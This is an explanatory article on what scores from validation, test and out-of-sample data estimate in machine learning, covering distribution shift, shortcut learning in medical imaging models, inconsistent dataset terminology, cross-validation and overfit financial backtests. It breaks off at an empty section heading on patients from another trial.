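# Out-of-sample, validation and test data in machine learning, and what each says about distribution shift

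## What a score on held-out data estimates

Held-out data is data that developers set aside while fitting a machine learning model, so that they can later measure how the model does on cases not used in the fitting. Reports also speak of "out-of-sample", "validation" and "test" data, sometimes meaning the same thing and sometimes not. Whatever the data is called, a score on it is an estimate, and what it estimates depends on whether the data could have influenced the developers' choices and whether it comes from the same distribution (roughly, the same source under the same conditions) as the data the model learned from. A good score on untouched data from the old source is not evidence that the model will also work somewhere new, though readers often take it that way.

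### Populations, samples and the three data sets

A program that receives an X-ray image and returns a diagnosis, ill or healthy, is an example of a classifier. The image is the input, X, and the correct diagnosis is the label, Y. Developers train the program by adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, until its answers match the labels on a large collection of examples. They want the program to be right about other patients, since doctors already know the diagnoses in that collection.

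In statistics, the population is the full set of cases one wants to draw conclusions about, and the sample is the set of cases one has. Sarle (1997) borrowed both terms from statisticians in *Neural Network FAQ, part 1 of 7*, a guide for an internet newsgroup, remarking that neural-network researchers had no agreed word for either. The distribution, P, gives the probability of every combination of input and label in the population. For hospital A, it covers what share of patients are ill and how often a certain kind of image goes with a certain diagnosis. A sample is independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when each item is a separate draw from the same P. Picking images at random from hospital A's archive comes close to this, but picking ten images from each of a hundred patients does not, because two X-rays of the same chest have a lot in common.

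A model can do very well on its training examples and badly on everything else. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes the extreme case of a program that stores every training image with its label. The program labels those images perfectly but can only guess at any others. The general problem is called overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in the sample that do not hold in the population.

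Developers divide the sample to detect overfitting. Sarle takes his definitions of the parts from B. D. Ripley's 1996 textbook, and they are still the usual ones. The training set is for fitting the parameters. The validation set, which some call the tuning or development set, is for choosing among models or settings, such as the number of units in a neural network. The test set is only for measuring the finished model. Some writers swap the names "validation" and "test". A third set is needed because choosing is also a kind of fitting. If developers compare fifty candidates on the validation set and keep the best, its lead reflects both better performance and luck with those particular items, so its validation score is too high on average.

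### From an average to an expected error

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the quantity that an evaluator is usually after as an expected error. For a model f and a distribution P it is

R(f, P) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ], with (X, Y) drawn from P

where ℓ is the loss, a number for how bad a prediction is. The simplest loss for a classifier is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. R(f, P) is then the share of cases that f would get wrong if cases from P kept arriving forever, and one minus that share is the accuracy. Nobody has an endless supply of cases, so nobody can observe R(f, P). An evaluator can compute the average loss on n test items:

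R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

If f is fixed and each test item is drawn from P, the expected loss on each item is R(f, P) by definition. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, so the expected value of R̂(f) is also R(f, P). This makes R̂(f) an unbiased estimate of R(f, P). Any one test set may give a figure that is too high or too low, but these errors average out over many test sets.

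Holding f fixed is legitimate only if the test items had no influence on which f the developers ended up with. The training set fails this condition because training picked f for its small losses on those items. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* therefore treats the test error of a finished classifier as ordinary estimation of a mean, and the training error as biased.

Freiesleben and Zezulka say the inference needs enough test data, drawn i.i.d. and independent of the model. They set no condition on the distribution of the training data. Test items from any distribution Q give an unbiased estimate of R(f, Q), whatever data f was trained on, but no estimate for any other distribution. When developers split one collection at random, the test items come from the training distribution, so the score measures in-distribution performance, as *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution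 Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out.

### How far off the estimate can be

Write p for the model's true accuracy on P. Each test item is then like the toss of a weighted coin that comes up "correct" with probability p, and the variance of one such toss is p(1 − p). Variances of independent tosses add up, so the average of n tosses has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error:

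standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

An interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy contains p for roughly 95% of test sets. Calculating the standard error requires p, which the evaluator doesn't know, so the evaluator uses the measured accuracy instead.

Because n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items. The standard error is largest when p is one half. For that worst case, Dive into Deep Learning calculates that about 2,500 items bring one standard error down to one percentage point, and 10,000 items bring two standard errors down to the same level. Hoeffding's bound, which holds exactly at any sample size and does not rely on the normal approximation, requires roughly 15,000. Many popular test sets have about 10,000 items, and the textbook is mildly critical of the thousands of papers that celebrate gains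 of one point or less.

Scores on smaller test sets are noisier than most readers expect. At 2,000 items and 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.9 points for each model. This fits the warning in *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software package for such calculations, that a two-point gap between two language models on a few thousand items is often within the noise. On very small test sets, the formula itself becomes unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that error bars of this type are usually much too narrow below a few hundred items. For example, if a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, though a model with a true accuracy of 86% would get the same score about one time in twenty.

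The right error bar depends on which kind of accuracy it describes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The standard error above is too large for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation from sampling questions and the benchmark's questions are fixed. It applies to generalized accuracy, but only for questions from a single distribution.

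### A mark in the corner of the image

Suppose that one scanner at hospital A stamps a small mark on its images and that staff send most of the sick patients to that scanner, so the mark agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of images. A model trained on A's archive could end up using only the mark, classifying patients as ill if it is present and healthy if it is absent. An evaluator then tests this model on 1,000 images drawn at random from A, which the developers never saw. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or 0.0069, so the evaluator reports an accuracy of about 95%, plus or minus 1.4 points. That figure is a correct estimate of how the model does at hospital A.

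At hospital B, half the patients are ill, and the mark is unrelated to the diagnosis. Let m be the share of B's images with a mark. The model is right about ill patients with a mark, who make up m/2 of all patients, and healthy patients without one, who make up (1 − m)/2. These shares add up to one half for any m, so the model's accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

Testing on 10,000 images from hospital A would narrow the interval from 1.4 points to 0.4, and testing on ten million would narrow it almost to nothing, around the same 95% score. The standard error measures random variation in sampling from hospital A's distribution and uses no information about hospital B.

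A model can score higher on new data from the hospitals it was trained on than on data from other hospitals. Medical researchers call the first kind of test internal and the second external. They often score models by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. That gap is so wide that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images, and a network could recognise the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. The pneumonia model trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images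 from them and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

To check the explanation, the same researchers built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals. Models trained with a tenfold difference between the hospitals scored higher internally than those trained on a balanced set, but this gain did not appear in Indiana. Models trained on a single hospital showed no significant drop in Indiana, but this is weak evidence that they generalize, because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide.

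The closest real counterpart of the scanner mark is a hip-fracture model. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found that a network could identify the scanner model from the X-ray almost without error (AUC 1.00). Their fracture model had an AUC of 0.78 on a random test set. When they selected test images so that patients with and without fractures matched on variables such as age, scanner and department, the AUC fell to 0.52, about chance. All the patients came from the same source, so the change in selection was enough to shift the distribution. Another group's fracture model kept its AUC of 0.99 on a similarly matched test set, though that group had fewer variables to match on. A good internal score therefore doesn't always depend on confounding variables, but it takes a further test to find out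 whether it does.

Sometimes performance drops sharply even between similar places. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports models that did well on held-out X-rays from their own data set but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from another. The researchers expected images from a single region to contain fewer misleading cues, but found the same pattern there.

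### Two separate questions

Whether the developers could have used the data and whether it resembles the training data are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

| | Same distribution as the training set | Different distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Could have influenced development** | A random tenth of hospital A's images, on which the developers compare candidate models | Images from hospital B that the developers use to tune the model |
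| **Could not have influenced development** | A fresh random draw from hospital A's old patient population, which an outsider makes after the developers have frozen the model | Images that hospital B first takes after the developers have frozen the model |

The cell for the fresh draw from A's old population is the one that misleads people. Nobody on the development team had access to this data, yet the model that uses only the mark still gets 95% on it. Keeping data from the developers prevents their choices from affecting the score, but it doesn't make the score a reliable estimate of performance at a different hospital.

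Tuning on hospital B's images has the opposite problem. The conditions are new, but if the developers keep whichever candidate does best at B, its score there will tend to be too high, for the same reason that a validation score is. Yu and colleagues count this kind of model selection among the ways information about the test data leaks into a supposedly clean trial. The images from B are still useful. Testing on them once would have exposed the mark-reading model, and a poor score even after tuning is evidence of a real problem, because selection pushes scores up.

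A test set stored on the developers' own server belongs in the top row even if they never opened it, because they could have, and an outsider can't check whether they did.

### Three ways for a distribution to change

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the distribution of the data it is later applied to. "Out-of-distribution" describes data from any distribution other than the training one, though some writers use the term more narrowly. The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be factored as P(X)·P(Y|X) or as P(Y)·P(X|Y), so researchers classify shifts by which factor changes.

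In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation of label to input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. It also describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly using differences such as age and hormone levels, and a test set split at random from the same data would have shown similarly high accuracy.

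In label shift, the frequency of the labels, P(Y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X|Y), stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives "prevalence shift" and "prior probability shift" as other names for it. Accuracy may not reveal label shift. For example, a test that is right for 95% of ill patients and 95% of healthy ones has 95% accuracy however many patients are ill, but the share of its positive results that are correct falls from 95% when half the patients are ill to 16% when 1% are.

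In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input should get a different label. The medical survey's example is a patchy pattern on chest X-rays that radiologists would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might label COVID-19 afterwards. Some definitions also require P(X) to stay the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) allows it to change too, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the literature often doesn't specify what happens to the factors a definition leaves out.

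Whether the move from hospital A to hospital B is covariate shift or concept shift depends on what X is. If X is the whole image and the lungs show the disease clearly, P(Y|X) is the same at both hospitals, and a doctor who looks at the lungs is right at either. Images that pair a mark with healthy lungs are rare at A and common at B, so P(X) changes and this is covariate shift. If X is only the mark, which is all the model uses, P(Y|X) changes and this is concept shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that covariate shift can still hurt a classifier that is worse than the best possible one, and a classifier that ignores the lungs is worse.

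Dive into Deep Learning also gives an extreme case, in which the inputs keep the same distribution but every label flips between cat and dog. A model that was 95% accurate before the flip is 5% accurate after it, and nobody could detect the change from the unlabelled images. Without some assumption about how two distributions relate, a test set from one puts no limit on the error on the other.

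## Naming each data set by what it was used for

The name of a data set should tell readers what the developers used it for. "Validation set" often doesn't, because machine-learning researchers mostly mean the data they use to choose a model, while many medical researchers mean the data they use to check the finished model. A reader who assumes the wrong meaning can mistake a score inflated by model selection for an independent measurement, or the reverse.

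### Fitting, choosing and measuring

C. M. Bishop's 1995 textbook *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition* describes a procedure that uses the three sets in turn. Developers train several networks on the training set and keep the one with the smallest error on the validation set, which Bishop calls the hold-out method. They then confirm that network's performance on the test set.

A year later, Ripley defined each data set by whether it was used for fitting, choosing or measuring. Ripley used "parameters" both for what developers fit on the training set and for what they tune on the validation set, so Sarle added bracketed explanations when he quoted the definitions. Developers fit the weights during training and use tuning to settle the architecture and similar choices, which researchers now usually call hyperparameters.

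Sarle concluded from these definitions that any data developers use to choose the best of two or more networks is a validation set, whatever they call it, and that a test set is one they never use that way. If a team runs five models on its "test set" and publishes the best score, that set was a validation set and the score is probably too high. By the same rule, a hospital's "validation cohort" is a test set if nobody used it to choose anything.

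A data set's name can differ from its use. The organisers of GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, withhold the test set labels, so researchers commonly report results on the validation split. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) calls that split "the de facto test set in community practice". It is a test set by Sarle's rule only if the same researchers did not also use it to make choices. A data set can also keep its name from an earlier project. *Can Prosody Aid the Automatic Classification of Dialog Acts in Conversational Speech?* describes experiments on a "development test set" of 19 conversations, which, according to a footnote, was named for its role in earlier work on word recognition.

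In 2002, Sarle also complained that the machine-learning literature often reverses "validation" and "test", and called this the field's "most blatant example" of confused terminology. He was contrasting that literature with the neural-network textbooks. Later medical writers, however, tend to treat machine learning as the field with the settled usage.

Early stopping makes the three names hard to apply, even for careful users. A neural network usually passes through its training data many times and eventually starts to overfit. With early stopping, developers check the network on a validation set during training and stop when its score there no longer improves. The validation set is then part of the training procedure, although no weight is fitted to it directly. Sarle reports a proposal by Greg Heath to call the data used to adjust the weights the "design set" and to use "training set" for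 the design and validation sets together. Sarle saw considerable merit in the idea but noted that few people had adopted it.

### How medicine came to use the word for the final check

Walston, Seki and colleagues (2024), in *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine*, trace the medical use of "validation" to a time when researchers usually built models from hand-crafted features, without internal settings that needed a separate data set for tuning. Once they had built a model, they only had to test it unchanged, and they called this validation, which is close to the everyday meaning of the word.

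The 2015 TRIPOD guideline, a checklist for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, made it standard to say that researchers "develop" a model and then "validate" it, internally or externally. According to Walston and colleagues' comparison of guidelines, TRIPOD has no separate word for tuning, and both fitting and tuning fall under development. PROBAST, a 2019 tool for judging the risk of bias in such studies, follows the same pattern.

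CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, adopted the machine-learning terms in 2020. It referred to training, validation ("tuning") and testing partitions, although the checklist itself used "validation or testing" to suit both kinds of reader. Walston and colleagues expected later guidelines for medical AI to follow CLAIM and adopt "training", "validation" and "test". Instead, the two main guidelines published in 2024 moved away from the word "validation".

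*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the successor to TRIPOD, uses "evaluation" where the 2015 version had "validation". A note to the glossary explains that "validation data" in machine-learning studies can mean either the data for tuning or the data for measuring performance. The paper also states that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". This is a further objection to the word, which suggests that a model can pass once and for all. The old term survives in one place, the glossary entry for "internal validation", which means evaluation on the population in which the researchers developed the model.

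*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) updates the checklist based on a survey of physicians, AI scientists, editors and statisticians. Of 73 volunteers, 72 completed both rounds. The update discourages "validation" as ambiguous and suggests "tuning" or "model optimization" for the step between training and testing. It recommends "internal testing" for tests on a held-out part of the original data and "external testing" for tests on data from elsewhere, such as another institution.

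### One design in two vocabularies

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) shows how the two vocabularies give different names to the data sets in the same design. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. Their development set had 128,175 images from three Indian eye hospitals and EyePACS, a US screening programme. They used 80% of it to fit the weights and the other 20%, the "tuning set", to decide when to stop training and how to prepare the images. They then measured the finished algorithm's performance on two "clinical validation sets", one with 9,963 images from EyePACS and one, Messidor-2, with 1,748 images from three French hospitals.

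Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019), in *Reproduction study using public data*, repeated the work as closely as they could with public images. They kept the 80/20 split and the two final checks but renamed the data sets, and they told readers about the renaming.

| What the images were for | Gulshan and colleagues | Voets and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the weights | Training set | Training set |
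| Choosing settings and when to stop | Tuning set | Validation set |
| Measuring the finished algorithm | Validation sets | Test sets |

A reader who matches the two papers' data sets by name will compare the wrong numbers. The original's AUCs of 0.991 and 0.990 on "validation sets" correspond to the reproduction's 0.951 and 0.853 on "test sets". Voets and colleagues could not say why their results were so much worse. They had only one grade per image where the original had several, and they also listed differences in tuning, errors in the original and a misreading of its method as possible causes. Their paper also uses "validate" in the medical sense in its abstract, which ends by calling for more replication studies "to validate deep learning methods".

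Machine-learning researchers and doctors can misread "validation" in opposite ways. A machine-learning researcher who sees only the original's summary, with its results "in 2 validation sets", may suspect that the team tuned the algorithm on those images and trust the result too little. In fact, the team took even the cut-off scores for calling an image positive from the development set. A doctor who reads "validation accuracy" in a machine-learning paper may mistake a tuning score for a final check.

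Walston and colleagues point out that most of the original authors were AI specialists who used the machine-learning terms in other journals. These authors seem to have switched to the medical terms for the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. A 2018 *Lancet* paper on head scans made the same switch. A 2020 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper on detecting swelling of the optic nerve instead used "training", "validation" and "testing" sets and defined all three in an appendix.

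### A count of 201 papers

In *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) studied how common each usage is in papers on deep learning for diagnosis from medical images cited by two systematic reviews. They excluded 105 papers that did not use "validation" or "validate" for any step of development, which left 201 papers from 125 journals. Four reviewers read the full texts to determine which step the term referred to in each paper, and they settled unclear cases in a meeting with a fifth, more experienced person.

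The word meant only tuning in 118 papers (58.7%), only testing in 74 (36.8%), and both in 9 (4.5%). A reader who always assumed the machine-learning meaning, tuning, would have been at least partly wrong about 83 of the 201 papers (41%).

Medical and non-medical journals had almost the same share of papers that used "validation" for tuning alone (58.8% and 58.3%), although only 36 papers came from non-medical journals and all of them were about medical images. The study found an association only with the journal impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. The odds of using the word for testing were about twice as high in journals with an impact factor of 5 to 10 as in journals below 5 (P = 0.042). The estimate for journals above 10 was similar, but it was based on 18 papers and was not statistically significant. This evidence is weak, and Kim and colleagues warn against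 treating it as a reason to adopt the more prestigious journals' usage.

They worried that the mixed usage "may inadvertently exaggerate" how well algorithms perform, in the eyes of people unfamiliar with machine learning. That is plausible, but, as they acknowledge, the study counted words in papers and did not measure any effect on readers. It also mostly reflects one year, since 150 of the 201 papers appeared in print in 2018. The headline finding is arguably less worrying than the fact that 68 papers, about a third, did not test on held-out data at all, which no change of wording would have fixed.

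Both usages were still in use in 2025 and 2026. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for grading prostate biopsies with "development", "tuning" and "validation" cohorts. The team leaves the validation cohorts untouched until it has frozen the design, and names TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM among the guidelines it follows. *A comprehensive system for eyelid analysis using deep learning* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides its images into a training set of 1,365, a tuning set of 329, an "internal validation set" of 427 and an "external validation set" of 406.

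Outside medicine, *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) sets aside a fifth of its data as a "hold-out test set" and takes a "validation" subset from the rest for tuning. *Myovox* (2026), on recognising speech from the electrical activity of facial muscles, describes tuning every setting on 760 validation sentences and using the 400 test sentences once. Even a 2026 guide to the checklists, *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, still uses the older words, presenting CLAIM as a checklist for "model development and validation studies".

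### Cross-validation and the tune set

The term "cross-validation" adds to the confusion because, despite its name, the procedure can be used for either validation or testing. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into five parts, train a model on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for scoring. They then average the five scores. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, in which each part is a single item.

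Sarle's rule also applies to cross-validation. If developers use it to compare twenty settings and keep the best, the best average score is a validation score. If they fixed every setting beforehand, the average measures how well that way of training a model works on data from the same source. Mulliqi and colleagues use cross-validation in the first way, to compare designs during development. Collins and colleagues list it among the methods of internal validation, which is the second way. Walston and colleagues note that the parts of the data it holds out often serve as internal test sets, despite the name. Kim and colleagues left the term "cross-validation" out of their count because they considered it a fixed compound.

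Some authors use "cross-validation" for a single split, in which the training and held-out data never swap roles. *Feasibility and patient acceptability of a novel artificial intelligence-based screening model*, a study of retinopathy screening, reports randomly assigning 58,790 images to training and holding out the other 8,000 for "internal cross-validation".

In language processing, the validation set is usually called the "development set" or "dev set". *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* (van der Goot, 2021) proposes adding a fourth set because the dev set now has two uses. It argues that researchers once used the dev set only to compare versions of a new model, and that neural networks added a second use. Researchers now also score the network on the dev set after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and keep the network from the best-scoring epoch. This makes every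 version's dev score a little too high before anyone compares the versions. Researchers who noticed this began comparing versions on the test set instead, which makes test scores unreliable sooner.

To check for such a trend, van der Goot took 100 random papers each from the 2010 and 2020 editions of ACL, a leading conference, and counted the new models scored on test data in each paper. Half of the 2010 papers tested fewer than four models, compared with only a quarter of the 2020 papers. The count fits his explanation but doesn't establish it, since the 2010 papers also more often used data sets made for a single study.

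Van der Goot proposes a "tune set" used only to pick the epoch. The dev set can then be used to compare versions, and the test set to confirm the final result. Sarle had raised nearly the same problem two decades earlier, when he asked whether early stopping and the final choice between networks should share a validation set. Early stopping picks from many candidates, so sharing the set gives networks trained with early stopping an unfair advantage. A fourth set uses up data, which Sarle thought could matter with 100 cases but hardly with 100 million. For the final run, Van der Goot suggests returning the tune set to the training data and using the dev set to pick the epoch.

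The benefit is modest in his own experiments. He trained two programs for grammatical analysis on nine data sets, with and without a tune set. Using a tune set often changed which settings were best, but it did not significantly change the final test scores on any data set. His conclusion mentions a clear improvement for one of the programs, which these test results do not support. The better argument for the tune set is that it makes scores on the dev set more trustworthy for analysing errors. He adds that cross-validation would not solve the problem, because developers can overfit to the dev set inside each fold.

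Van der Goot's "tune set" is narrower than medicine's "tuning set". Gulshan and colleagues used their tuning set both to decide when to stop training and to choose how to prepare the images, but van der Goot would use a different set for each.

### Standard words or a definition in every paper

Walston and colleagues want researchers in medical AI to standardise on "training set", "validation set" and "test set", with "tuning set" as an acceptable alternative to "validation set". Kim and colleagues think that trying to enforce any one usage is likely to be "futile", because "validation" is a technical term in machine learning and an ordinary word for testing everywhere else. They would still like journals outside machine learning to recommend the technical sense, but at a minimum they want each paper to define the word early on. Walston and colleagues also ask for definitions.

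The evidence so far supports Kim and colleagues' view on enforcement. A 2019 review in *The Lancet Digital Health* proposed the terms "training", "tuning" and "validation test set". Walston, Collins and Tejani and their respective colleagues have also recommended terms, making four sets in about five years. Researchers who follow the guidelines still use "validation" in their titles.

Far more people read a paper's title and abstract than the methods section, where terms are defined, so it helps if the terms themselves are unambiguous. "Tuning set" and "test set" are good candidates, since readers from either field are likely to understand them correctly, although van der Goot uses "tune" more narrowly. It is probably best to use those words and also to state which decisions each set informed. For the retinopathy study, one sentence would be enough: the tuning images determined when training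 stopped and how the team prepared the images, and no choice depended on the two final sets. It would then matter little whether the team called the final sets "validation", "test" or "evaluation" data. None of the groups has measured whether any of these remedies helps readers, so this is a judgement about what ought to work.

### What the names leave out

Readers can't infer a data set's distribution from a name that describes its role. *Myovox* kept a split that followed the order of recording, and its validation sentences turned out to be about nine points harder than its test sentences. Tuning on the validation set should have raised the score there, but the difference between the two sets was evidently larger than that effect.

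Collins and colleagues try to include the distribution in their definition of evaluation data. According to their glossary, evaluation data should be representative of the population in whom doctors will use the model. But calling a data set "evaluation data" doesn't show that it meets this requirement.

The terms "internal" and "external" are somewhat more informative, but they describe where the data came from. The EyePACS images in the final check of the retinopathy algorithm came from the same screening programme as many of the development images. Even so, 28.1% of the development images showed disease serious enough for referral, compared with only 7.8% of the final ones, because the team had deliberately included extra abnormal images for training. The final set was neither a held-out part of the development data nor from an unrelated institution, so it is not obvious which of CLAIM's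 two terms fits it. Walston and colleagues report that TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST count data collected later at the same hospital as external, but that not everyone agrees.

The label "external" also doesn't indicate how much performance will change. Messidor-2 was external to both retinopathy algorithms. The original had practically the same AUC there as on the EyePACS images, while the reproduction's AUC dropped from 0.951 on EyePACS to 0.853 on Messidor-2. Part of that drop may come from the grades, which the reproduction had per patient and not per image. The original team mainly suggested that the reproduction had overfitted to the cameras and patients of the single EyePACS collection it was trained on. In the team's own experiments, such overfitting had lowered AUC by about ten points. The size of a shift depends on the training data as much as on the test data, so a label on the test set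 is not enough to indicate it.

Mulliqi and colleagues use a finer scale. They call a cohort internal if the development data included its laboratory and scanner, partly external if the data included only its scanner, and fully external if the data included neither. Their tuning cohorts also come from laboratories and scanners outside the development data, so even within one study, data from elsewhere may have been available during development. The scale is an improvement, but it still classifies cohorts by where their slides came from rather than by how different the slides look.

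Measuring a difference between data sets requires figures for each. In Song and colleagues' study, the median age was 57 in the training set and 49 in the external set, and men made up 25% of the training set and 48% of the external set. CLAIM's 2024 update asks for such information, including the characteristics of the patients in each partition and any systematic differences between partitions. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 review of programs that look for disease around dental implants, graded its studies against CLAIM and found that none reported patient characteristics by partition or tested on external data.

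## Working out what a report means by out-of-sample

Researchers disagree about whether cross-validation is an out-of-sample test because they mean different things by "the sample". The Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining's *Out-of-Sample Evaluation* (2017) lists it as one, along with holdout evaluation and prospective evaluation. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, give it as an example of "in-sample validation". In the encyclopedia, the sample is the data that developers fit a model to, so the data they leave out in each round of cross-validation is outside it. For Hieronymus and colleagues, the sample is the whole collection of patients. Forecasters and financial researchers often mean everything that a model's developers could have known about when they built it. A good out-of-sample score therefore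 supports a different conclusion under each definition.

### Data left out of the fitting

A companion entry, *Out-of-Sample Data* (2017), defines the term as data "not used to learn a model". By this definition, a validation set is out-of-sample even if developers have compared fifty candidate models on it, because they fitted no parameters to it. A good validation score shows that the model has done more than memorize its training examples, but selecting the model on the same data may have inflated the score.

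The Encyclopedia of Machine Learning and Data Mining warns that cross-validation and holdout evaluation can overestimate performance on future data, especially when the data set is not a true random sample of the cases the model will be used on. The warning does not apply to prospective evaluation, in which the test cases arise after the model is finished.

### Data that did not exist yet

If an economist publishes a forecasting model in 2010 and someone scores it in 2016 on the five years in between, nobody can have adjusted the model to fit those years. A good score therefore shows that the model worked over that period without the benefit of hindsight. It is also some evidence that the model can cope with ordinary change, because conditions will have changed a little since the training data was collected. It does not show that the model will work in a later period when conditions change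 more.

Many researchers replay the past instead of waiting years for new data. For example, they fit the model on data up to the end of 1988, forecast 1989, add 1989 to the training data, forecast 1990, and so on. This is a pseudo-out-of-sample test, which financial researchers usually call a backtest. The fitting procedure never has access to the year it is forecasting, but the researcher already knows what happened. Someone who designs a trading strategy in 2018 knows about the crash of 2008 and which older strategies survived it, and may have run the replay many times before reporting one result. Splitting the data by date doesn't remove this knowledge. A language model has a similar advantage if its training text runs past the test date.

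*A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) shows how badly a replay can mislead. Its example strategy buys New York Stock Exchange shares whose ticker symbol has S as its third letter and bets against those with U as the third letter. The strategy did well from 1963 to 1988 and even better from 1989 to 2015. Over the whole period it earned nearly 6% a year after adjusting for risk, and it gained nearly 50% during the financial crisis. But the letters have nothing to do with how a company will perform, and the strategy was found by searching through thousands of letter combinations.

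Some arithmetic shows why the later period was no protection. Suppose a researcher tries 2,000 worthless strategies, each with a 5% chance of looking good in each half of the record. About 100 will look good in the first half, and about five of those will also look good in the second. The researcher would have a 5% chance of being fooled if they tested only one of the 100 on the second half, but is almost certain to be fooled if they test them all and report the best.

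Stricter statistical thresholds help, but not enough. Arnott and colleagues describe a search of 2.1 million strategies in which 17 survived a correction for the number of attempts, all of them peculiar. One divides a measure of company debt by the rent the company is due to pay four years later. More data would be the best remedy, but there are fewer than 700 months of good share-price records, and researchers can't generate more by experiment. The proposed protocol therefore first requires researchers to state an economic reason for the strategy before looking at the data. Arnott and colleagues distrust reasons given afterwards, since the opposite result might have been just as easy to explain. Requiring a prior reason reduces the number of candidates, but researchers still know the history they have lived through.

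### Stock-return predictors after publication

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) compared backtests with what happened next, using 97 company characteristics that 80 published studies had linked to later share returns. For most characteristics, they calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of shares ranked highest on that characteristic and betting against the fifth ranked lowest. They did this for three periods: the one used in the original study, the time between the end of that period and publication, and the years after publication.

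The average return was 0.582% a month in the original period, 0.402% in the gap before publication and 0.264% after publication. In a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record, returns were 26% lower than the original level in the gap and 58% lower after publication. Arnott and colleagues cite a similar drop for eight popular strategies, from 5.8% a year before publication to 2.4% afterwards.

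Overfitting may not explain the whole 58%, because a market can also change when people read about it. Suppose investors really undervalue a certain type of share. Once this is published in a journal, traders buy those shares, the price rises, and later buyers earn less, even though the original finding was correct. This is concept shift, because the same characteristic now goes with a different return.

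The dates help separate the two causes. A pattern that existed only by chance in the original data should vanish as soon as that data ends, whether or not anyone publishes it. Overfitting should therefore show up in full during the gap before publication, and the further fall of 32 percentage points after publication needs another explanation. McLean and Pontiff attribute it to traders who learned from the articles. They also treat the 26% as an upper limit on overfitting, because some traders will have read drafts of the papers.

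Other results support this account. Investors increased their bets against the shares that the predictors rank lowest, relative to those ranked highest, during the gap, and increased them further after publication. Returns after publication were higher for predictors whose shares are costly to trade, as one would expect if trading had eroded returns on the others. A drop of 53% remains after adjusting for anything that affected all the predictors in the same month, so a general decline in such returns over the decades does not explain the pattern.

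The upper limit is less certain than it sounds, however. The fall during the gap was 0.150 percentage points a month with a standard error of 0.077, so the 95% interval runs from about zero to about half of the original return. Predictors with the best original results also fell furthest. Overfitting would produce that pattern, but so would traders putting most of their money into the most profitable strategies. A later paper, *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, tested both explanations on a large set of published strategies. The year of publication alone accounted for 30% of the variation in how much they decayed, which fits either explanation, while the other important variables were related to overfitting. There is good evidence that publication has some effect, but exactly how much each cause contributes is still uncertain.

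### Patients from another trial

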